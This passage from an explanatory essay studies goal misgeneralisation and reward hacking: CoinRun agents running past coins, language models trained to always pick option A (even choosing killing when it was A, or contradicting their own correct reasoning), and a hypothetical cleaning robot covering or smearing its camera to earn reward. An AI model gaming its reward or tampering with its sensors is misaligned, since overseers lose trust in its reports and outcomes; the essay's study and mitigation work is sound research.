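The critics' argument leaves open which of several aims a policy will acquire. Langosco and colleagues tested this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but usually ran past the coin to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

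The input of the reward did not cause this failure. The game gave the reward only when the agent actually reached the coin, and the coin was visible on the screen. But "go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level.

Success rates can hide this failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

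Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Both choices fit its training, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the designer intended.

Cohen regards such behaviour as a failure to test hypotheses, and he expects this failure to limit how capable these agents can become. An agent that still received rewards could try one goal and switch to another if it earned nothing. The CoinRun agent could not do this because the researchers did not train it further in the new levels.

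### Always answering A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a version of this experiment with language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into questions with four options and trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families by reinforcement learning. In one condition they shuffled the options, and in the other the correct answer was always option A. The reward was right on every question in both conditions, but when the answer was always A, a model could earn it without doing any mathematics. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

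Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67 per cent after training with shuffled options. When the correct answer was always A during training, it scored 26 per cent, close to chance, and chose A 99 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1-8B's score fell from 82 to 31 per cent. However, the larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems and rarely defaulted to A. The models received the same kind of reward on the same questions, so the reward alone does not explain which strategy each one learned.

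Some models still reached the right answer in their reasoning but then chose the wrong option. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one drink cost $2 more than another, then chose A, which was $3. Mishra and colleagues counted how often this happened. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rate was 19 per cent by a strict check of the final number and 66 per cent according to another language model. Under the strict check, it never happened after training with shuffled options.

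The habit also spread to a very different question, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B had to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it by honest work. When killing was option A, the trained model chose it in 84 per cent of 50 samples, compared with 4 per cent before training. It never chose killing when that was option B, so it had learned to prefer a position rather than violence. For most of the larger models, the rate of choosing killing stayed near zero.

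This experiment made the shortcut unusually attractive because the models had to answer before they could reason. In the first stage of training they gave only a letter, and in the second they reasoned only after answering. "Always choose A" is also closer to a habit than to a goal a model plans to reach. The results are good evidence that a correct reward can train the wrong behaviour, but weaker evidence about the aims of models that plan.

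Earlier training can also influence which behaviour a model learns. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) finds that fine-tuning a language model on one behaviour can bring out another that the model associates with the same character. It also describes work by Li and colleagues, who train a model on documents about the desired behaviour to shape how it generalises from later fine-tuning.

### Training on cases where the aims conflict

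To separate two aims, training has to include situations where they require different actions, and reward the intended action. For the cleaning robot, these are rooms where Cover is available. The input of the reward matters in these rooms because Clean earns 0.40 more than Cover under the state-based reward but 0.14 less under the camera reward. Training in them would therefore teach the robot to clean under the state-based reward and to cover its lens under the camera reward.

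A few such rooms may not be enough to rule out a policy that covers the lens whenever it can. Suppose the reward is state-based and Cover is available in a share α of the training rooms. This policy then falls short of the best average reward by only 0.40α. If training stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best, this one qualifies as long as α is at most 2.5 per cent. In later use, with Cover always available, it would lose 0.40 in every room. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. The result shows that such a policy can meet the stopping criterion, but not that training will produce one.

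In experiments, the share of training cases needed varies with the task. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement in CoinRun when 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed about 10 per cent in two of their grid worlds and 1 per cent in a third. But the training cases don't always have to cover the whole range. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level later found coins anywhere.

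Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing the training levels according to regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and what the policy earns there. A robot that covers its lens has no regret in rooms without Cover and a regret of 0.40 in rooms with it, so a program that looks for high regret will keep choosing rooms with Cover. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum also comes within that margin of the best reward in any mixture of the same levels. (This version of the theorem assumes that the policy sees the whole level, and the bound is looser if it does not.)

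Their strongest method worked even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, but it had access to the exact best score for each level. With estimated scores, it did worse than ordinary training in a maze with keys and chests. If no training level separates the goals, the program must be able to create new levels to find one that does.

The designer needs a way to produce cases that would expose a wrong aim, and a reward that is still correct in those cases, but does not need to know in advance which wrong aim the policy might learn. A simulator can provide both, because the designer can cover the simulated lens and still read the state of the room. Outside a simulator, someone has to check the room by other means in the cases where the usual sensor is wrong.

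The policy must also be able to tell these cases apart. If somebody else has hung a perfect picture of a clean room over the lens before the robot arrives, the robot's history of observations and actions may be the same as in a room that is clean. It then has to act the same way in both rooms, whatever it is trained to pursue.

Even suitable cases may not remove an aim that the policy has already learned. Mishra and colleagues took the models trained with the answer always at A and trained them for another 200 steps with shuffled options. Qwen2.5-3B almost completely stopped contradicting its own reasoning. But two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A for about 84 per cent of 50 questions on subjects such as biology and logic. The model also still chose killing in 70 per cent of samples when it was option A. Similarly, a cleaning robot that has learned not to hang pictures over its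 lens might still smear the lens.

Cohen considers training an agent with paper in front of the camera and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. The camera hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which is more complicated but still fits every reward. He thinks it worth investigating whether enough such cases could make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to take seriously. A simulator that gives no reward for a dirty room behind a covered lens refutes the idea that reward follows the camera, but it cannot refute the idea that reward follows the number the simulator stores for the room, because that number has produced every reward the agent received.
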